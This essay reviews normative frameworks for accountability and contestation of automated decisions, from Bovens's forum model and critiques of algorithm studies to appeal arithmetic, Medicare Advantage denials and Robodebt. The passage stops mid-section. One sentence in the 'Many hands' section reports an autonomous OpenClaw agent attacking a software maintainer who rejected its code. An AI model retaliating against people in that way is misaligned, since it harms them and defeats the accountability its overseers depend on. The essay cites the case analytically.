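# Accountability and contestability for automated decisions: normative frameworks beyond individual redress

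## What are accountability and contestation in automated decision-making?

An automated decision is a decision about a person that software makes, or that an employee makes while relying heavily on the software's output. Such decisions determine who gets a loan, a job interview or a public benefit, and whose account on an online platform stays open. Accountability means that one party has to justify its conduct to another, which can judge the justification and impose consequences. Contestation means challenging a decision, or the system behind it, and demanding a response. The two depend on each other, since without accountability nobody would have to answer a challenge.

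In this debate, the decision-maker is the organisation that uses the system to decide, the decision-subject is the person the decision is about, and a vendor is a company that supplies the system.

### A refused loan

Suppose a woman applies to a bank for a loan. The bank runs her income, debts and payment history through a statistical model that it bought from a vendor. The model estimates the probability that she will repay and gives her a score of 0.73. The bank lends only to people who score at least 0.80, so a loan officer sends her a refusal.

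The score estimates how likely the applicant is to repay, and it can be wrong. The threshold is a choice the bank made when it decided how many bad loans it was willing to make. Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, use the philosophers' term "inductive risk" for this acceptance of error, and they treat setting its level as an ethical decision. If the scores are well calibrated, meaning that they match actual repayment rates, about 73 of every 100 applicants at 0.73 would have repaid, but the bank refuses all 100. The applicant may well be one of the 73, even though the software worked as the bank intended.

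### Who answers to whom

Most writing on algorithmic accountability borrows its model from Mark Bovens, a public administration scholar who was studying whether European Union institutions were accountable to anyone. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (Bovens, 2007) describes accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, the person or body to which the actor owes an account. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

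In the loan case, the actor is the bank. The forum might be a court, a financial regulator or an ombudsman (an official who investigates complaints). In its account, the bank would need to explain why it relies on this model and why it set the cutoff at 0.80, as well as stating that the score of 0.73 fell below it. The forum could then ask whether the income figure was right, or how often people with such scores default, and judge whether the refusal was sound. The consequences might be a fresh decision, a fine or bad publicity.

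Scholars have disagreed about whether the last element, consequences, belongs in the definition, and some would stop at reporting and debate. Bovens keeps it because the possibility of consequences, even if none follow, distinguishes being held to account from only providing information. He avoids the word "sanctions" because it would exclude ombudsmen, many of whom get results without the power to punish anyone. The forum does not have to impose the consequences itself. For example, an audit office can expose waste and leave parliament to put pressure on the minister.

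This narrow definition excludes several things that organisations like to call accountability. If the bank publishes the model's code on its website, that is transparency, which a forum may need but which does not oblige any particular body to scrutinise anything. If the bank consults customers before it adopts the model, that is participation, which is useful but comes before the conduct that somebody would have to judge. Metcalf, Moss and colleagues (2022), in *A relationship and not a thing*, find a similar confusion in the phrase "algorithmic accountability", which invites people to look for accountability inside the algorithm. In their view, accountability exists only between the parties, and two parties are too few, because a regulator that depends on companies to assess themselves tends to drift towards the companies' priorities. The public therefore needs a way, usually through the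 courts, to challenge the regulator too. The applicant needs this as well, because she is seldom the forum herself and depends on how well some other body does the job.

Bovens's model is harder to apply when the bank denies that it owes anyone an explanation. Johnson (2022), in *Algorithmic Accountability in the Making*, extends the model well beyond government, to a friend who has betrayed a secret and a company facing a boycott, and finds that it works best where both sides already accept the obligation. Where they don't, the model seems to imply that no accountability exists, and therefore that no one can defy it. Johnson instead treats accountability as a practice that develops over time. Residents who demand to know what a factory releases into their water may have no legal right to an answer, but their demand can help create the expectation that factories must give one. Johnson judged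 in 2022 that accountability for algorithms was at roughly this stage.

### Accountable in one sense and not in another

Even an actor that accepts its obligations may face several forums at once, each with its own standard. Bovens calls this the problem of many eyes. A bank, for example, answers to its shareholders for profit, to its regulator for solvency and to the courts for discrimination, and a lending threshold that satisfies one may not satisfy another.

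Some of the confusion arises because the word "accountability" has several senses. *The Concept of Accountability in AI Ethics and Governance* (Lechterman, 2021) distinguishes three, taking the names of two from the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron. Forensic accountability means establishing who caused a past wrong and what they owe for it. Agent accountability arises when a principal delegates power to an agent and checks how the agent used it, as an employer does with an employee. Accountability as a virtue is a settled readiness to answer for one's conduct, welcome scrutiny and repair harm, and an organisation can have it to varying degrees.

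The World Bank shows how widely agent and forensic accountability can differ within one institution. Ruth Grant and Robert Keohane, whose work Lechterman cites, found it remarkably accountable to the governments that authorise it but remarkably unaccountable to the people its decisions affect. Its defenders mean agent accountability and its critics mean forensic accountability, so both can be right.

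The same thing can happen with the loan. The bank's credit department may report faithfully to the board, keep defaults within target and document every change to the model, all of which is agent accountability. But the applicant delegated nothing to the bank. She complains that the bank wronged her, and a description of its internal controls does not address that complaint.

Lechterman is also wary of asking too much of accountability, because it checks conduct against a standard but cannot supply one. Functionaries who faithfully carry out a genocidal regime's orders are, in many respects, perfectly accountable. If the agreed standard is that the bank must apply the 0.80 cutoff to everyone alike, the bank passes by doing so, but whether the cutoff is fair remains open. Lechterman does allow that accounts are worth having before people agree on standards, because they expose egregious wrongs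 and inform the debate over standards.

### Explanation, recourse, appeal, redress and contestation

The applicant could ask the bank for several things, and the words for them are easy to mix up.

- An explanation is information about how the system works or why it produced this result, for instance that her credit-card debt pulled the score down.
- Recourse is a change she can make to her own situation to get a different decision, with the decision rule taken as given, such as paying off the card and applying again.
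- An appeal is a request that a reviewer, inside the bank or outside it, reconsider the refusal.
- Redress is correction of, or compensation for, a wrong done to her, such as the loan itself or the extra interest she paid elsewhere.
- Contestation covers any challenge to the decision, the system or its use that demands a response, and an appeal is one form of it.

The distinction between recourse and contestation matters most in practice. According to Huang and Grote (2026) in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, recourse aims to change a future decision, while contestation aims to change a past one. Freiesleben and colleagues add that recourse assumes the decision was valid, whereas contestation starts from the possibility that it was wrong. A bank that responds to a complaint about a refused loan with advice about credit-card debt therefore leaves the complaint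 unanswered. Huang and Grote also point out that recourse presumes cooperation, while contestation is adversarial and the organisation may have reasons to hide its errors.

Scholars disagree about how broadly to define contestability. Huang and Grote define it narrowly, calling a decision contestable when the person concerned receives information that gives her grounds to demand its reversal or review. They contrast this with a broader account by Kars Alfrink and co-authors, in which contestability also protects people from illegitimate and unjust decision-making. *From Stem to Stern* (Balayn, Pi and colleagues, 2024), a proposal for a workshop Alfrink co-organised, applies the idea to an AI system's whole life cycle, from data collection to its effects on society. The narrow definition is useful because it specifies what information engineers should provide. But it offers little to an applicant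 who accepts every figure in her file and thinks the threshold is wrong. Her objection requires a broader definition, in which contestability is the degree to which people can in practice challenge and change a decision or a system.

### What a challenge can be aimed at

In 2019 the Australian government proposed ethical principles for AI, including one that people should be able to challenge "the use or output of the algorithm". Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021), in *Conceptualising Contestability*, read the 116 published responses and analysed the 65 that touched on contestation or remedies. Many respondents wanted the principle to also cover the algorithm's design, its training data and decision rules, the role of human staff, and effects on whole groups. Microsoft thought the word "algorithm" was too narrow and preferred "AI system".

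For the loan, these possibilities reduce to four targets.

| Target | What the applicant would argue | Who could put it right | Who else would benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data | Her file shows a missed payment that was someone else's | The bank, or the agency that supplied the record | Usually nobody |
| Output | The file is correct, but 0.73 understates her chance of repaying | A reviewer at the bank, perhaps with the vendor's help | Perhaps applicants with similar files |
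| Decision rule | 0.80 is too high, or the model should ignore postcodes | The bank's management for the threshold, the vendor for the model | Everyone the rule wrongly shuts out |
| Use of the system | The bank should not decide loans by score at all | The bank's board, a regulator or a legislature | All applicants |

"Data" here includes both the applicant's own file and the records the vendor used to build the model. Either can be faulty, but a fault in the vendor's records affects the decision rule for everybody. Several of the Australian respondents doubted that individuals could do much about training data or design, which are complex and mostly hidden from them. The lower rows of the table also involve decisions that a loan officer has no power to make. An applicant who phones the bank will probably reach somebody who can correct the record of a missed payment but cannot change the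 threshold.

### Many hands

The table depends on somebody being able to tell whose fault the refusal was, and often nobody can. Bovens calls this the problem of many hands, citing a 1980 article by D. F. Thompson on the moral responsibility of public officials. Many people contribute to a policy, and many leave before it takes effect, so an organisation's conduct can come from what he calls "fatherless traditions and orphaned decisions".

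The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in 1996. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which she co-authored, restates the argument for machine learning. In the original version, responsibility is hard to assign at four levels: companies produce software without any one person responsible for all the choices; separate teams write separate parts, some of them borrowed from outside; programs depend on other programs; and the hardware may be at fault instead of the code. Nissenbaum listed three more barriers to accountability: people excuse errors as inevitable "bugs", they blame the computer, and firms claim ownership of software while disclaiming liability for it.

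Machine learning involves more people in a decision. Somebody has to turn a vague aim ("lend to reliable people") into a quantity that a model can predict. Others choose the data, pick a type of model, train many versions, select the best by some measure, and monitor how it performs in use. Cooper and colleagues note that harm can arise at any of these stages and grow at later ones. Developers also build on general-purpose models that other companies have trained, and many people may have worked on each of those.

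According to *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026), the division into modules can lead each contributor to take responsibility only for the component it directly controls. In *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution*, Sharma and Molamohammadi (2026) review the literature and regulations on hiring software, where employers are legally responsible for tools they cannot inspect and vendors see little of how customers use them. A program that reads CVs may show no bias by itself and still contribute to discrimination once an employer combines it with a particular ranking algorithm and cut-off. Sharma and Molamohammadi argue that even if everyone cooperated, no single party would see enough to audit the whole system. A lender could have the same problem. The vendor may have built a decent model from another bank's customers, and the lender may have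 chosen 0.80 sensibly for its old scoring system. The fault would then lie in the combination, which neither of them tested.

A forum still has to decide whom to call to account. Bovens lists four options: the organisation as a body, the person at the top, any member on behalf of all, or each individual in proportion to what they did. He finds the last the fairest, but it requires knowing who did what, which is hard to establish when many hands contributed. Calling the organisation avoids that inquiry and seems the best starting point for automated decisions. The bank chose the model, set the threshold and sent the refusal, so it should answer for the decision, whatever it may later recover from the vendor. Cooper and colleagues lean in a similar direction when they recommend strict liability, which makes a party pay for harm without proof of fault, for some harms that many hands produce.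 They distinguish liability from accountability, though. A bank could meet its liability by compensating the applicant and still have given no account of why it refused them.

Drawing on 15 papers and 27 interviews with AI professionals, *No One to Blame* (Nguyen, Späthe and colleagues, 2026) argues that in some arrangements no party exists that could answer for what happens, and that better standards or audits achieve nothing until the arrangement itself changes. Its test case is OpenClaw, an open-source program that carries out long tasks with little supervision. One OpenClaw agent attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its code, and the person running the agent could not be identified. A bank, by contrast, is identifiable and has something to lose. It can be the right party to answer and still not know why the model gave 0.73, because the vendor will not tell it. The bank could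 have made that information a condition of buying the model.

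## Do interpretive critiques of algorithms explain what accountability requires?

Even if the vendor disclosed everything and the bank could explain why the applicant scored 0.73, a regulator would still have to decide whether the reason was good enough. Lechterman argued that accountability involves checking conduct against a standard that has to come from elsewhere.

Much of the research on algorithms by sociologists, anthropologists, geographers and media scholars is interpretive critique. It shows what algorithms mean, how people make them and whose power they carry, but sets no standard for judging them. Many of these scholars come from science and technology studies, which examines how scientific facts and machines get made. The philosopher Seth Lazar (2024), in *Governing the Algorithmic City*, complains that critics of algorithms too often treat power as wrong in itself and never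 explain when it would be acceptable. If he is right about these scholars, the regulator could learn a great deal about credit scoring from their work without getting help in deciding about the bank.

### How the critics work

At a May 2013 conference on "Governing Algorithms" at New York University, a participant asked what an algorithm actually is. Ziewitz (2016), in *Governing Algorithms*, connects the question to a story that scholars had been telling, which he calls the "algorithmic drama". In the first act, powerful algorithms sort, judge and rule over everything from search results to welfare. In the second, they turn out to be inscrutable, so writers call for disclosure, audits or reverse engineering. People then take the secrecy as another sign of power, which reinforces the story. *What Should an Anthropology of Algorithms Do?* quotes two quips popular among critics: either you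 are already a "slave to the algorithm" or "the algorithm is gonna get you".

Ziewitz recommends studying algorithms more closely. Historians who did this found that the credit scores of Fair, Isaac, an American scoring company, had a long material history. Researchers who followed the bots that police Wikipedia found that the bots' work depended on the surrounding infrastructure. Such studies tend to find databases, staff and habits where there had seemed to be a single powerful algorithm. Ziewitz admits that this creates a difficulty for ethics, because a simple claim such as "the algorithm caused this harm" often does not hold up under empirical research. He ends the essay by asking the young man's question again.

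Neyland (2016), in *Bearing Account-able Witness to the Ethical Algorithmic System*, studied one system from inside the project developing it. A group of companies and universities was using €2.8 million of European Union money to build "ethical" video surveillance for two airports and a state railway. The coordinator wanted the system to show operators less footage and automatically delete most of it (perhaps 95%), and to do both without new algorithms. The software looked for people in forbidden areas, people walking the wrong way, and abandoned luggage. Roughly, it would treat luggage as abandoned if a person and a bag separated, the bag stopped moving, and the two stayed some distance apart (say 2 or 10 metres) for some time (say 10 or 60 seconds). An operator would then get a text alert and could open a short clip.

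Operators complained that a picture of a bag did not tell them who had left it, so the engineers added software that traced a person's likely route backwards and forwards through the footage. This was hard to reconcile with the aim of showing less. In tests, the system also repeatedly classified glare from airport floors as abandoned luggage.

Neyland wanted to make all this "account-able". The hyphenated term comes from ethnomethodology, the study of how people make everyday activities intelligible to one another. An action is account-able in this sense when competent people can recognise and make sense of it. He reported his findings to an ethics board made up of one member of the European Parliament, two data protection officials, two privacy academics and two people from civil liberties groups. The board asked whether the system profiled people and how long it would keep a suspect's features.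 In response, the computer scientists made sure that nobody could load a person's details in advance and that descriptive data was deleted along with the video.

This is one of the better examples of description helping a forum, because the board could ask precise questions only after somebody had told it how the system worked. But Neyland concedes that the account-able approach "did nothing on its own to address questions of accountability". That also took the board as a forum and the coordinator's three aims as a standard. Neyland had set aside the usual ethical tests of consequences or principles because he thought they treated an unfinished system as fixed, but the board still expected him to say how far the system was meeting its aims. When automatic deletion left stray files behind in testing, somebody had to decide whether that counted as failure, and knowing how the files got there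 would not settle it.

In *Seeing without Knowing* (2018), Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford question the remedy that the algorithmic drama recommends, which is to open the black box. They attack the assumption, quoted in *Beyond mystery* (Reddy, Cakici and Ballestero, 2019), that "seeing a phenomenon creates opportunities and obligations to make it accountable". They argue that opening the box may never connect author, algorithm and consequences firmly enough for anyone to be held to account. This claim is about what transparency can achieve, so it can be true whatever one thinks makes a lending rule fair.

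### Lazar's objection

According to Lazar, much normative work on digital technology is "reflexively critical". It finds moral faults in existing systems but seldom explains why they are faults, because it assumes that readers already share the author's values. It also assumes that "naming power is enough to criticise it", and doesn't try to distinguish permissible power from impermissible power. Other writers go straight from criticism to a remedy, such as a regulation or a technical fix. Lazar thinks both approaches fail to argue for the principles that ought to govern this kind of power, which leaves the criticism shallow and the remedy without a clear purpose.

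Lazar thinks the critics are right to be suspicious of algorithmic power. If A has power over B, then B risks wrongful interference, and the two don't stand as equals. If A has power over everybody, the society isn't governing itself. But these are reasons to demand a justification, and Lazar believes that one is sometimes available. People will not give up search engines and online markets, so somebody will have the power that comes with running them. Platforms also shape what users can do to each other. When one user harasses another, the platform must either exercise power over the abuser by blocking the abuse or leave the victim exposed. Lazar concludes that some algorithmic power is morally necessary. A critic who treats all of it as a fault can't distinguish a platform that protects the victim from one that silences her.

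Lazar thinks that critics of algorithms have a much weaker excuse for stopping at description than critics of other kinds of power. Nobody controls a language or a custom, so it is hard to say who should change it or how, and he allows that critics may then reasonably keep quiet about remedies. By contrast, Mark Zuckerberg could decide to alter Facebook's News Feed to slow the spread of polarising posts, and the change reached billions of people. If someone can change the system, it makes sense to ask what that person ought to do with it.

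Lazar writes about systems that stand between people, such as platforms and search engines, and he excludes software that only informs a judge's bail decision. The bank's model probably falls outside his definition too. I think the objection still applies, because it depends on somebody being able to change how the power is used, and the bank can change its threshold at any time. A bigger problem is that Lazar doesn't name the people he is criticizing in the passage. We have to judge whether he is being fair one author at a time, and older versions of the argument help because they name their targets.

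### Foucault's missing criteria

Lazar refers to Michel Foucault, the French thinker whose studies of prisons, medicine and sexuality influenced many of today's critics of algorithms. Foucault described a modern kind of power that works through everyday routines. His example was the Panopticon, Jeremy Bentham's design for a prison in which inmates never know whether a guard in the central tower is watching, so they learn to watch themselves. Foucault studied how such power operated and set aside the question of whether it was legitimate.

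Fraser (1981), in *Foucault on Modern Power*, thinks this suspension was fruitful because it let Foucault see politics in schools, hospitals and families, which people who looked only at the state had missed. But she is troubled by his talk of "domination" and "subjugation" and his call for resistance, and asks what grounds he has for them.

Fraser considers several readings of Foucault. His words may be neutral, like a general's description of a battlefield, but then they can't explain why anyone should prefer struggle to submission. He may have replaced the liberal vocabulary of rights and limits with some other set of norms, but Fraser can find no sign of what they were. Or he may have been using the liberal norms after all without saying so, since the disciplined society seems wrong because it violates people's dignity and autonomy. In that case he contradicted himself, because he also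 treated those norms as an instrument of domination.

Fraser traces the confusion to Foucault's habit of calling too many things power. Every social practice constrains people. Even a conversation needs rules about what counts as a sensible reply. So constraint alone can't be an objection to a practice, and Foucault needed criteria for telling acceptable forms of power from unacceptable ones.

In lending, too, any rule excludes somebody unless the bank lends to everyone who asks. A bank that requires a score of 0.80 from all applicants and a bank that requires 0.80 from men and 0.90 from women both exercise power. Both also use the score to exclude people, so that fact gives the regulator no reason to treat them differently.

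Jürgen Habermas developed Fraser's criticism further. Olson (2014), in *Genealogy, Cryptonormativity, Interpretation*, reports that Habermas also faulted Foucault for failing to reflect on the historical contingency of his own kind of critique, and for keeping too little distance from the practices he criticised. Relying on norms without declaring them became known as "cryptonormativity".

### Winner's empty box

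Fraser thought Foucault condemned too much without saying why, whereas Langdon Winner, a political theorist who writes about technology, worried in the early 1990s that a group of sociologists condemned nothing. These social constructivists explained a technology's success by looking at the groups that had shaped it, instead of assuming that the best machine had won. Winner admired their rigour. But according to AcaWiki's *Upon opening the black box and finding it empty*, a summary of his 1993 article, he called the box they had opened "a remarkably hollow one" and objected that they hardly looked at what technologies did to people once built. He argued that by concentrating on the "relevant" social groups, they overlooked people who were affected by a technology but had no part in making it, and that by declining to take up moral questions, they accepted things as they were.

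Aibar (1996), in *The Evaluative Relevance of Social Studies of Technology*, replied to an earlier version of the same argument by saying that Winner mistook a rule of method for a view about values. A constructivist won't explain a machine's success by saying that it worked better, because the groups involved had to settle what counts as "working". It doesn't follow that every machine is equally acceptable. One can study impartially how credit scores replaced the judgement of bank managers and still think that a particular score is unjust.

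That seems right, and it refutes the charge that such research makes moral judgement impossible, but it doesn't show that the research contains any moral judgement. Aibar admits that his colleagues had given too little explicit attention to evaluation and that their work risked becoming a purely academic concern.

In his second, more ambitious reply, Aibar doubts that weaker groups need scholars to give them what Winner wanted, a core of moral concerns from which to oppose bad technology. He thinks these groups usually know their interests quite well but lack practical tools and resources, and that constructivist research can help by showing that a design which looks settled can be reopened. He has a point, since the refused applicant already knows that she minds being refused. But her regulator will also hear from savers who don't want the bank to take more risks, and perhaps from borrowers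 who would pay for its losses through higher rates, and they know their interests too. Aibar wants the groups to meet on "better and more democratic" terms, but he doesn't defend that standard.

### Can the standard stay unstated?

One can also concede that the critic's standards are hidden but deny that this is a fault. In *Genealogy as Critique* (2013), which Olson reviews, Colin Koopman argues that Foucault was trying to show how and why people came to take certain practices for granted, not to deliver verdicts. A history of credit scoring could be very useful to the loan applicant in this way. She can't object to the bank's use of scores until somebody realises that banks might decide differently, and the history can show her that possibility. But it only raises the question of whether banks should use scores. Koopman thinks that Foucault's late work, on how the ancient Greeks governed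 themselves, needs norms from elsewhere before it can criticise the present.

Olson thinks such critique doesn't need to state its norms, and he defends this "cryptonormativity" as a virtue. *Discipline and Punish*, Foucault's book on prisons, opens with the gruesome public execution of Damiens, who had tried to kill the French king, followed by a dull list of rules for prisoners. Foucault never states a principle, yet the reader comes away suspecting that the rules are also horrifying in their own way. Olson says this works because Foucault understood the background culture he shared with his readers and knew which parts of it to appeal to.

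This is a convincing account of why the book is powerful, but it depends on readers sharing the background, and the parties to a loan dispute often won't. In the collection that Ziewitz introduced, Tal Zarsky is sceptical of the common claim that credit-ranking algorithms are flawed and discriminatory, and proposes a different set of values for judging them. If scholars writing for the same journal issue respond differently to credit scoring, a bank and the person it turned down probably will too.

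The political theorist Michael Walzer argued in *Interpretation and Social Criticism* (1987) that critics don't need to discover or invent a morality, because they can interpret the one their community already has. His model is the prophet Amos, who condemned the rich of Israel by appealing to commitments they professed. Similarly, if the bank advertises that it treats every customer as an individual, but its model marks people down for their postcode, a critic can hold the bank to that claim. Unlike Olson's Foucault, Walzer's critic openly states the shared principle behind the criticism, so the bank can dispute it.

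In his 1983 review of Walzer's *Spheres of Justice*, the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin objected that where people disagree about what justice requires, there is no shared meaning to appeal to, and a critic who insists on one is just taking a side. Walzer allowed that readings of a tradition compete and that the argument between them never finally ends. A prophet may be able to tolerate that, but a regulator has to give the bank an answer, and if lenders and borrowers read the tradition differently, it needs a reason for preferring one reading. So Walzer shows that interpretation can yield standards, but mostly for the easier cases, in which an organisation is breaking a promise it still claims to keep.

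### Does Amoore lack a standard or refuse one?

Louise Amoore's *Cloud Ethics* (2020) is the hardest case for Lazar's objection, because Amoore has thought about standards and seems not to want them. She is a political geographer who studies machine learning at borders, in policing and in surgery. She starts from "the opacity, partiality, and illegibility of all forms of giving an account" (quoted in Erin McElroy's review of the book), whereas most writers on accountability want to make the inner workings of algorithms visible. On this view, human beings can't fully explain themselves either, so a demand that algorithms do so rests on a mistake about what an account can be.

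Amoore's argument about authorship takes the problem of many hands further, because a model also learns from thousands of earlier interactions with people. In a review of *Cloud Ethics*, Jeffery (2021) takes her to conclude that no individual can be responsible for what the model does. When New York City considered a bill to publish the source code behind its automated decisions, Amoore thought this would not be enough, because what the system does far exceeds what anybody wrote down. She would rather have people argue about the weights, the numbers that set how much each factor counts. In counter-terrorism, changing the weights alters how many innocent people the system flags, and some of them may die as a result. Scientists have warned against politicising the weights because even the people who build these systems don't know exactly how they work, but Amoore takes their warning as a reason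 to politicise them.

These omissions look deliberate. Amoore describes politics as "the impossibility of resolving all problems with a solution", and a list of permitted and forbidden algorithms would be an attempt at a solution. Till Straube, in Dwyer and O'Grady's review forum on *Cloud Ethics*, praises the book for going well beyond the moral question of what algorithms "may or may not do". Jeffery counts the absence of recommendations among the book's greatest merits.

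Amoore still makes some judgements. She writes of the "violences and injustices" of algorithms, and to call something an injustice is to say that it ought not to happen. Her attachment to doubt seems to support at most a duty to keep decisions open to challenge, which is worth having but doesn't tell a reviewer which challenges should succeed. Suppose a decision were bad whenever it turned many uncertain inputs into a single output and hid the uncertainty. The bank would then be wrong to convert a 73% chance of repayment into a flat refusal, but it would also be wrong to approve the loan, and so would a bank manager who went by instinct, because every decision closes off an alternative.

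Her case against single authors is persuasive as far as it goes, but it doesn't excuse the bank, which chose to use the model.

McElroy complains, more practically, that the book often seems remote from people who are fighting these systems. Tenants at Atlantic Plaza Towers in Brooklyn organised and stopped their landlord from installing facial recognition. Aibar could cite them as proof that people don't need scholars to supply their values. But the tenants could hardly have won by dwelling on the partiality of all accounts. They took a position on what the landlord may or may not do, which is the question Straube is glad to leave behind.

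### Calls from within the field

Reddy and colleagues, interpretive scholars themselves, argue that their field can't stop at complaining that nobody is accountable for algorithms. They tested the usual approach, tracking down the author, on a harmless example. *Generated Detective* is a 2014 comic that Greg Borenstein made largely with software. A script pulls sentences from old detective novels, finds matching photographs on Flickr and makes them look like comic art. The three scholars wanted to reprint some panels and tried to find out who could give permission.

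Reddy and colleagues could have traced one passage to a 1922 novel by Joseph Smith Fletcher, and perhaps some of the pictures to their photographers. They didn't need to, because the novels were out of copyright, the photographs were free to reuse, and a short exchange of emails with Borenstein settled the matter. Although he had written none of the sentences, he could answer for the comic because copyright law gave him a way to do so. Reddy and colleagues conclude that accountability is a question of who should be made to answer, which is different from who wrote the code. This is an advance for automated decisions because it moves the inquiry from the software to the rules that determine who has to respond.

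It also brings them close to the problem that Lazar describes. Copyright law had already settled who must answer for the comic. In harder cases, they write, the law may protect "parties that we would want to make responsible". They leave open why we would want to make those parties responsible, and who "we" are, because they say they are not proposing a method for distributing accountability.

Donia (2022), in *Normative Logics of Algorithmic Accountability*, approaches the matter from the other end and asks what people expect accountability to do. Writers present it as a good thing, Donia observes, without making clear what normative work it is supposed to perform. The research literature turns out to contain five different "normative logics". Each would lead a regulator to put a different question to the bank, roughly along these lines:

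- *Verification:* does the model perform as the bank says it does?
- *Representation:* did the people it affects have a voice?
- *Social licence:* does the wider public accept this way of lending?
- *Fiduciary duty:* has the bank looked after the interests of those who depend on it?
- *Legal compliance:* has it obeyed the law?

*Algorithmic accountabilities and health systems*, a later article, uses the same scheme but replaces representation with participation and lists fiduciary duty and plain compliance as the fourth and fifth logics. The logics can give different answers about the same case, which matters more than their labels. The bank might have an accurate model and a clean legal record but have consulted nobody. A critic who calls it unaccountable and the bank's lawyers, who call it fully accountable, may be applying different logics, and Donia's scheme lets a regulator see that.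 The scheme doesn't rank the five logics or say which of them a bank must satisfy.

### Where the objection lands

Lazar's objection is most damaging to the writing that Ziewitz mocked, which treats algorithms as alarming because they are powerful and more alarming because they are secret. Both distrust this writing, but Ziewitz wants to replace it with better descriptions and Lazar with better principles. The objection also applies to Amoore, though more as a disagreement than a charge of carelessness. She has reasons for refusing a rulebook, but she still calls some outcomes unjust without giving a way to tell them from the rest. It applies to Reddy and colleagues only when they need to say who ought to be responsible.

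This objection mostly doesn't apply to Neyland, who condemns nothing and acknowledges the limits of his method. Winner's older complaint fits Neyland better, but only partly, because Neyland arranged for a board to ask the questions his ethnography left out. The objection also doesn't apply to Ananny and Crawford as long as they are arguing about whether transparency works. Donia classifies other people's standards, which is a reasonable task on its own.

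Some scholars in the field do declare their values. In the issue that Ziewitz edited, Zarsky proposes explicit values, and Crawford draws on Chantal Mouffe, a political theorist who holds that democracy needs open conflict between opponents. Johnson, who works on ethics within science and technology studies, makes shared norms part of the definition of accountability. Lazar's claim is therefore defensible as a claim about "much" of the field, but not about all of it.

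Even someone who accepts Lazar's whole argument still needs description. Lazar follows the political philosopher John Rawls in holding that we can't choose principles for a society without understanding how it works. For example, a lender might keep its old cutoff of 0.80 when it buys a new model. Someone would need something like Neyland's patience to discover that the same cutoff was now turning away a different set of people. The regulator would then need a principle to decide whether the lender had wronged them.

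## Why does correcting individual decisions leave faulty systems in place?

If the regulator had such a principle and concluded that the lender's new model was wronging some applicants, letting each of them appeal would correct some decisions. But most people never appeal, and a successful appeal may leave the model unchanged.

### The arithmetic of appeals

Suppose a fraction a of the people harmed by a lender's wrong decisions appeal, and a fraction r of those appeals succeed. Appeals then correct a fraction a × r of the errors, regardless of how many decisions the lender makes or how often its model is wrong.

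To take purely illustrative figures, let N be 100,000, e 5%, a 10% and r 80%. Of the 5,000 people the lender wrongs, 500 appeal and 400 win, which leaves 4,600 errors standing. Appeals have corrected 8% of the errors, even though reviewers sided with the applicant four times out of five. Changing one number at a time gives these results:

| Change | Errors made | Errors corrected | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
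| None | 5,000 | 400 | 4,600 |
| Every appeal succeeds | 5,000 | 500 | 4,500 |
| Twice as many people appeal | 5,000 | 800 | 4,200 |
| The error rate falls from 5% to 4% | 4,000 | 320 | 3,680 |

Making the reviewers perfect would hardly help. Doubling the number of appeals would take a lot of publicity and legal advice, and would do less than half as much good as improving the model by one percentage point. If the lender doesn't change the model, the model will make another 5,000 errors next year.

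This calculation also overstates how many errors appeals correct, because it assumes that every error harms the applicant. If 2,000 of the 5,000 errors were loans to people who should have been refused, none of those borrowers will complain. Only the other 3,000 people have a reason to appeal, 240 of them win, and 4,760 errors remain. The lender will discover many of its bad loans when borrowers default, but it can't see whether the people it wrongly refused would have repaid. The few who appeal may be its only evidence that it refused good borrowers.

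The few people who appeal are not a random sample either. To appeal, a person has to know about the decision, suspect that it was wrong, and have the time and confidence to argue. People are more likely to do so if they have a strong case, a lot at stake, or a lawyer in the family. An 80% success rate on appeal therefore doesn't mean that 80% of all refusals were wrong. A low success rate wouldn't prove that the system was sound, because the people it treated worst might be the least able to complain.

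### Appeals against denied medical care

Medicare Advantage plans are private alternatives to Medicare, the American public insurance for older and disabled people, and 99% of their members need the insurer's prior approval for some kinds of care. *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), by the health policy organisation KFF, analyses data that insurers must file with the government. In 2024, insurers denied 4.1 million requests, or 7.7% of the total, in whole or in part. Patients and doctors appealed 11.5% of the denials, and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7% of the decisions appealed.

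Multiplying the two rates shows that insurers reversed about 9% of all denials, or roughly 380,000. Nobody challenged about 3.6 million denials. We don't know how many of those were wrong, so the 9% does not measure the share of errors that appeals corrected. But if just over one in ten were wrong, the unchallenged denials would contain as many errors as appeals corrected.

Appeal and reversal rates also vary widely between insurers, so no single rate holds generally. Members of CVS Health plans appealed 19.9% of denials, and members of Kaiser plans 1.6%. Centene reversed 95.5% of appealed denials, and Kaiser 51.0%. In traditional Medicare, which requires prior approval for far fewer services, patients in 2022 appealed only 1.5% of denials for certain medical equipment but won 63.9% of those appeals. For ambulance transport, they appealed 19.6% of denials and won 26.3% of the appeals. The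 higher success rate for equipment may mean that only patients with very strong claims appealed, or that those denials were wrong more often. The figures are consistent with either explanation.

These figures are weaker evidence about automation. Insurers use AI to review some requests, but the data don't record whether software or a person made a given denial, or even what treatment it concerned, so nobody can tell from them whether automated denials are wrong more often than others. KFF also cautions that a reversal may mean only that the first request lacked the right paperwork. The figures do establish that a company can reverse most contested denials while the vast majority of its denials go uncontested. Even patients who win may have waited for care their doctor had already ordered.

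### Robodebt

Part of the problem in Australia was that few people appealed, but the government also kept using an automated scheme even though an independent tribunal repeatedly found against it.

Robodebt was the popular name for an Australian scheme to recover overpaid welfare benefits. It began as a pilot in 2015 and went online in September 2016. Benefits depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, but the Department of Human Services took the total pay that employers had reported to the tax office and divided it evenly across the fortnights in the period. For example, a student might earn A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lose the job and claim benefits for the other half. Averaging would spread her A$13,000 over 26 fortnights, so she would appear to have earned A$500 in every fortnight on benefits, when she had earned nothing. The system would then calculate that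 she had been overpaid.

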